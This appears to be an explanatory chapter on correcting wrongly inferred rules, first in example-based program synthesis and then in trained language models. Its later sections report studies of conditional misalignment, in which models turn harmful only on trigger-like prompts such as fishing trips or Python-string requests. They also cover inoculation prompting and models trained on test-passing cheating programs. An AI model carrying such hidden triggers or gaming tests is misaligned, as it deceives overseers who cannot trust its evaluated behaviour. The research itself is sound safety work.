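Asking good questions identifies the right program only if it is among the candidates. Socrates's perfect score depended on the researchers making sure that it always was. When the right program is missing, the user's answer sometimes shows this. If she types "L.v.B." for Beethoven, none of the four rules fits, so the software can detect that it needs new ones. Multiple choice can hide the problem. Suppose Alice wants to keep her relatives' faces visible too, and imagines Person X and Person Y as her cousins. She would choose "None of the above", but with only the four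 programs from the example, Socrates would select the one that blurs everyone who isn't on the far left.

The candidates can also all be wrong in the same way. For Mao Zedong, all four rules for initials give "MZ". If the user always wants the family name's initial last, the right answer is "ZM", because Mao is the family name. Software that asks the user only when the rules disagree would not ask here.

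Language models can also agree on a wrong reading. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examines panels of five models that answer only if at least three, four or all five agree. How much protection this gives depends on whether the models make mistakes independently. Suppose each model misreads one request in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will misread the same request only about 3 times in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, all five will misread one request in five, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look more reliable than it is.

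Even with the right candidates, the test inputs may not include the case that matters. A column with no middle names and no lowercase words like "van" can't separate the first three rules for initials. Chan and Cotterell give a formula for how far this can go wrong. With a confidence of 1 − δ, a program that matches the right one on all N test inputs is wrong on at most this share of similar inputs:

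(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N

In this formula, p is the program's initial weight. For a program that starts with 1/64 of the weight, 64 test inputs and 95% confidence give a limit of about 11%. With 256 test inputs, the limit falls to about 2.8%. Both figures apply only to inputs like the test inputs, so they don't cover a kind of name that the model never generated. Socrates can describe situations beyond the available data, but only in terms its designers supplied. If it has no term for "relative", it can't generate a question about Alice's cousins.

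People also give wrong answers. Jha and Seshia assume in their theory that every answer is correct. This is reasonable for an automatic checker with a complete specification, but a user who had such a specification wouldn't need to give examples. In Barnaby and colleagues' study, even the multiple-choice answers were wrong 11.5% of the time. Socrates typically needed at least four questions. If errors are independent, the chance of answering four correctly is 0.885⁴, or about 61%. With the older kind of question, it is about 17%. A single wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right program, so Socrates's perfect score with simulated users is weak evidence of how often real users would get the right program.

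As with careless examples, the software can lower the weight of a rule that an answer contradicts instead of eliminating it. Suppose the software gives even odds to "all capitals" and "first letters of first and last words", and treats each answer as 90% likely to be correct. If the user types "ME" for Mary Ann Evans, the second rule rises to 90% instead of 100%. If she then types "JB" for Johann Sebastian Bach, it rises to almost 99%. But if she types "JSB", the two rules are even again, and one of her answers was probably a slip. Catching the slip takes an extra question, and it works only if she doesn't make the same mistake twice. Someone who has forgotten that middle names count will answer both questions wrongly, and the software will give the wrong rule even more weight.

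## How can a person correct a wrong reading once it is found?

Suppose the software has filled in the column of initials, and the woman notices "LvB" beside Ludwig van Beethoven where she wanted "LB". She could correct this in several ways, which differ in how much the software learns and how much work she has to do.

| Correction | What the software learns | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Type "LB" over "LvB" | The result for this name was wrong | Know the right answer |
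| Mark the L and the B in the name as "any capital letter" | Capitals matter, but these particular letters don't | Work out which features of the name matter |
| Reject the step "take the first letter of each word" | That step is wrong for every name | Read the program |
| Rewrite the rule as "take all the capitals" | The whole rule | Read the old rule and know a better one |

Typing over the mistake is the easiest correction, but it doesn't show why the result was wrong. A user who types "LB" over the result may object to lowercase letters, to middle words or only to the word "van", and "LB" is consistent with all three.

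### Giving another example

A counterexample removes every candidate that contradicts it, but the next candidate may be wrong too. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) describes a programmer who wants to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string. The first example is a jumble of 29 letters in which "bd" occurs four times.

| The programmer's example | The rule the software proposes next |
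|---|---|
| The 29 letters give "bd" | Take the last two letters |
| "cababc" gives "ab" | Take the second and third letters |
| "bcaaab" gives "aa" | List every pair except the first, and take the one that comes earliest in the alphabet |
| "xyzzzy" gives "zz" | Take the most frequent pair |

The second and third examples each got rid of one wrong rule, but another took its place. The alphabetical rule survived because the right pair happened to come early in the alphabet every time. The programmer could see from the code that alphabetical order was irrelevant, but had to invent a string to show this.

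Peleg and colleagues also prove that examples sometimes can't remove an unwanted step. Examples can only distinguish programs that give different results, and a program that needlessly reverses a list twice gives the same results as one that doesn't. The extra step doesn't matter to someone who sees only the finished column, but it does to a programmer who has to maintain the code.

### Pointing at what matters

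Gamut, a system for building video games by demonstration, let people explain their corrections without writing code. The user could press "Do Something" and demonstrate the right reaction if the game failed to react, or press "Stop That" if it reacted wrongly. These buttons only supplied more examples and counterexamples, so Gamut also accepted hints about what an example depended on.

McDaniel, in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, explains the hints with the example of a spaceship. A picture of the ship doesn't show its speed or direction, so the user draws an arrow from the ship to represent them. The user then moves the ship to the arrow's tip and highlights the arrow to show that it matters. Gamut can now look only for rules that connect the ship to the arrow.

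A hint like this would also help in Halbert's mail room, where the recording missed the user's glance at the parcel's weight. If the user highlighted the weight while making the change, the system would treat it as relevant, though it would still need more parcels to find the limit. Another system, Cima, also accepted negative hints, which marked an object as irrelevant.

Hints take little effort, but the user has to know what the behaviour depends on. McDaniel points out that a user who doesn't know how a behaviour works can't expect the system to infer it. The user also has to realize that the system lacks a fact, which is difficult when that fact seems obvious.

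Zhang, Lowmanstone and colleagues, in *Interactive Program Synthesis by Augmented Examples*, describe a tool that writes regular expressions from examples and lets people mark individual characters in them. In one case, a user who wants to accept phone numbers that may start with a plus sign gives some examples, then marks the plus sign as an exact character and the numbers after it as standing for any digits. Without the marks, the tool would have to guess which characters could change. The tool also shows similar examples and unusual cases, so the user can check what the new pattern accepts.

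### Rejecting part of a program

Programmers can also mark parts of the program itself. The tool that Peleg and colleagues built lets them ban a step, require one, or set how the program begins. The programmer with the letter pairs could ban the alphabetical step instead of inventing "xyzzzy". To help people judge unfamiliar steps, the tool shows what each one does to the examples.

The researchers tested this on 32 developers, only eight of whom had used the programming language before. One group could only give examples, another could only mark parts of the program, and a third could do both. Each developer worked on up to three tasks. The first two rows of the table show the range of medians across the tasks, and the last two combine all the tasks, including those the developers abandoned.

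| | Examples only | Marking parts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per round | 71–168 seconds | 50–61 seconds | 54–96 seconds |
| Number of rounds | 2–4 | 8–15 | 7.5–8 |
| Ended with a program that worked | 28 of 33 (85%) | 18 of 27 (67%) | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Ended with exactly the intended program | 10 of 33 (30%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 17 of 32 (53%) |

Marking parts was quicker than thinking of an example, but it took more rounds, and the total time didn't differ significantly. Marking also didn't produce more working programs, but its programs were cleaner. Many of the working programs in the examples-only group contained useless steps, which annoyed people. One developer complained that the tool "insists on using take(5) no matter what I do".

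When developers could do both, they marked parts of the program about two-thirds of the time, so the combination seems worthwhile for them. The woman with the column of names would probably do just as well with examples alone, since she never sees the program and wouldn't care about a useless step in it.

### Editing the rule

A user who can read the rule can also change it directly, which SMARTedit's users complained they couldn't do. Later work has often tried to make rules easier to read. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) mentions Wrex, which turns examples into readable code for data scientists, and SQLucid, which explains database queries step by step in ordinary language that the user can edit.

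But someone can understand a rule perfectly well and still not realize where it will apply. Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026), in *ValiAssist*, address this problem for teachers who check AI-written comments on students' programs. Their system turns one correction into a rule that the teacher can inspect before using it on the rest of the class:

1. The teacher rewrites a comment. For a student whose code is badly broken, she might add an invitation to office hours.
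2. A language model (GPT-4o) proposes several rules of the form "when this is true, make that change". ValiAssist tries them on the original comment and keeps the one whose result is closest to the teacher's version. The rule might be: when the code has "severe issues" and the comment has no "office hours invitation", add one.
3. The teacher reads the rule and sees which parts of the code count as "severe issues". She can change the rule or add examples of what should and shouldn't count.
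4. ValiAssist applies the rule to the other students' comments and highlights the text that triggered each change. The teacher accepts or rejects the changes, and can revise the rule and run it again.

The second step mainly tests the change itself. As Tang and colleagues note, a revised comment shows what should change but not when to make the same change again. The teacher may have been responding to the broken code or to the student's third failed attempt. She can catch a wrong guess about this only by looking at other students' work.

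Sixteen people with programming and teaching experience used ValiAssist and a simpler version in which the rules were plain sentences. The comments they approved with ValiAssist met 91% of their own criteria on average, compared with 57% in the simpler version. They also had four minutes to repair each of two faulty rules. On a test set that included new comments, the repaired rules were correct in 77% of cases with ValiAssist and 32% with plain sentences.

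People revised their rules more often with ValiAssist, 2.75 times on average in the main task compared with 0.44 with plain sentences. One participant using plain sentences wrote five rules, never looked at them again, and kept accepting changes that broke most of them. People didn't approve significantly more comments with ValiAssist or find the work significantly easier.

The repaired rules were still wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, a high rate for comments that go to students. In a separate test with 240 cases, rules that ValiAssist inferred from a single revision correctly identified whether a comment needed changing 68% of the time. Accuracy was only 65% when GPT-4o received the reviser's own written explanation instead. This suggests that much of the error came from applying vague conditions like "severe issues" rather than from inferring the wrong rule. A newer model would probably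 apply them better.

### One movement or every movement

A person often has to correct a robot while its arm is moving. People could redirect MolmoAct from one bowl to another by drawing a line, but the line corrects only that movement. It doesn't show whether the person wanted the second bowl because it was dirty, nearer or on the left, so the robot could make the same mistake again.

The man with the dinner table has a similar problem if he pushes the fork an inch closer to the plate. He may always want it there, or he may only be making room for a serving dish, so a robot that remembers the new gap may repeat a change he wanted only once. He can settle this by saying "just for tonight" or "do it this way from now on". People correcting animations in SketchDynamics also combined drawing with typing.

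### Training data that breaks the coincidence

Nobody can edit a neural network's rule directly, so developers usually correct a wrong rule with more training. The new examples have to be cases where the intended rule and the wrong one lead to different behavior, as they did in the CoinRun levels with a moved coin.

Adding good examples of any other kind can hide a fault without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

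The harmless recipes had taught the model to behave well when the subject was not fish. Since every fish recipe was poisonous, the data also fitted the rule "be harmful when the subject is fish". Harmless fish recipes would contradict that rule, just as a coin in the middle of a level contradicts the rule "go right".

The same thing happened when the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the coding data, 25.0% were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers to these Python-string prompts were still misaligned.

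### Naming the fault in the instruction

Sometimes developers can't get enough examples without the fault. In 2025, two teams independently published a method for training on the faulty examples anyway, which both called "inoculation prompting". The training examples include an added instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, which developers leave out when people use the model.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. The researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example. When tested without it, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. When they trained with an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned Spanish and almost never used all capitals.

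They suggest that this works because the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising. Training changes a model to make the example answers more likely. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training puts less pressure on the model to change how it speaks in general. The instruction has to describe the fault. When they tried the method on insecure code, an instruction that mentioned the hidden errors prevented most of the broader misalignment, but a nearly identical one that left them out did not.

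In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a false correlation like those in earlier examples. They trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. When they stated in the training instruction that reviews mentioning ambiance had higher scores, the trained model relied much less on those mentions. The best wording of the instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false correlation.

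They also trained a model on programs that passed the one visible test but failed on other inputs. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, even though every example was faulty. It had presumably learned something useful about writing code without learning to cheat.

The developer has to know about the fault in advance, so inoculation can't help with a coincidence that nobody has noticed. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" at stopping a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers. Wichers and colleagues recommend trying each instruction on the untrained model first and choosing the one that produces the most unwanted behaviour. In four of their five tests, the amount of unwanted behaviour predicted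 how well the instruction would work, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect on the untrained model, so the method couldn't distinguish between them.

### When the fault comes back

An inoculated model may still behave badly when a prompt resembles the training instruction. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by training GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After ordinary training, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to a prompt in the training format. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them gave that name in at most 1% of their answers. But restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the name back.

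So the models had partly learned to react to the words of the instruction, regardless of what the sentence meant. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found something similar with an invented word. Every test prompt that hinted at the training instructions made the model more misaligned, and negating the instruction often did too.

The problem is smaller when a model trains on answers it wrote itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, restoring the exact instruction made about 12% of GPT-4.1's answers to other questions misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with about 22% if it had trained on another model's. When it had trained on its own answers, similar or opposite instructions had no such effect. Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers.

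Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, argue that part of the trouble comes from adding the inoculation instruction to every example, so the model is never trained on the wanted behaviour without it. They set aside clean examples amounting to only 5% of the data and gave them varied, ordinary prompts. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and kept the instruction on the faulty examples.

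In all six combinations of models and faults, this left less unwanted behaviour than standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the small clean set worked about as well as using five to ten times as many different clean examples. Unwanted behaviour increased substantially when faulty examples got into the clean set, but leaving some clean examples among the faulty ones did little harm. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore leave it out of the clean set.

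Prompting for the fault still brought it back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened this effect by replacing some of the faulty answers that followed the instruction with clean ones. Replacing half of them reduced the unwanted behaviour by roughly half.

### Telling a repair from a patch

The woman has now typed "LB" for Beethoven and wants to know whether the software has learned the right rule. Three of the rules it might have switched to give "LB".

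| Name | First letter of each word, skipping "van" | First letters of first and last words | All capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig van Beethoven | LB | LB | LB |
| Vincent van Gogh | VG | VG | VG |
| Charles de Gaulle | CdG | CG | CG |
| Johann Sebastian Bach | JSB | JB | JSB |

Checking Beethoven again shows only that the software accepted the correction. Van Gogh is a new name but too similar to Beethoven to reveal anything. De Gaulle shows whether the software has learned about lowercase words in general or only about "van". Bach was right before the correction, so checking it again shows whether the new rule broke something. She needs both tests because the first rule passes on Bach and the second passes on de Gaulle.

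Software can do some of this automatically by keeping the rows the user has approved and running each new rule on them. But it should treat a row as approved only if she actually checked it, or it will preserve old mistakes along with the right answers. Testing each correction immediately, as Gamut allowed, also helps, because it's hard to tell which of several changes caused a new problem.

For a trained model, the fresh cases should include prompts that resemble the faulty training data, because a hidden fault is most likely to return there. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a thorough set of tests for inoculated models, covering prompts with no instruction, the original instruction, paraphrases of it, unrelated instructions, and indirect references to the kind of character the original instruction describes. The model that turned harmful when fishing trips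 came up would have passed if tested only on the standard questions.

Developers also have to recheck abilities and safeguards that seem unrelated to the correction. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation didn't significantly reduce performance on the main task when the data had no fault, but in one experiment the model became worse at following other instructions. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more willing to misbehave when asked. One of these, trained on the cheating programs, became more likely to comply with harmful requests unrelated to code.
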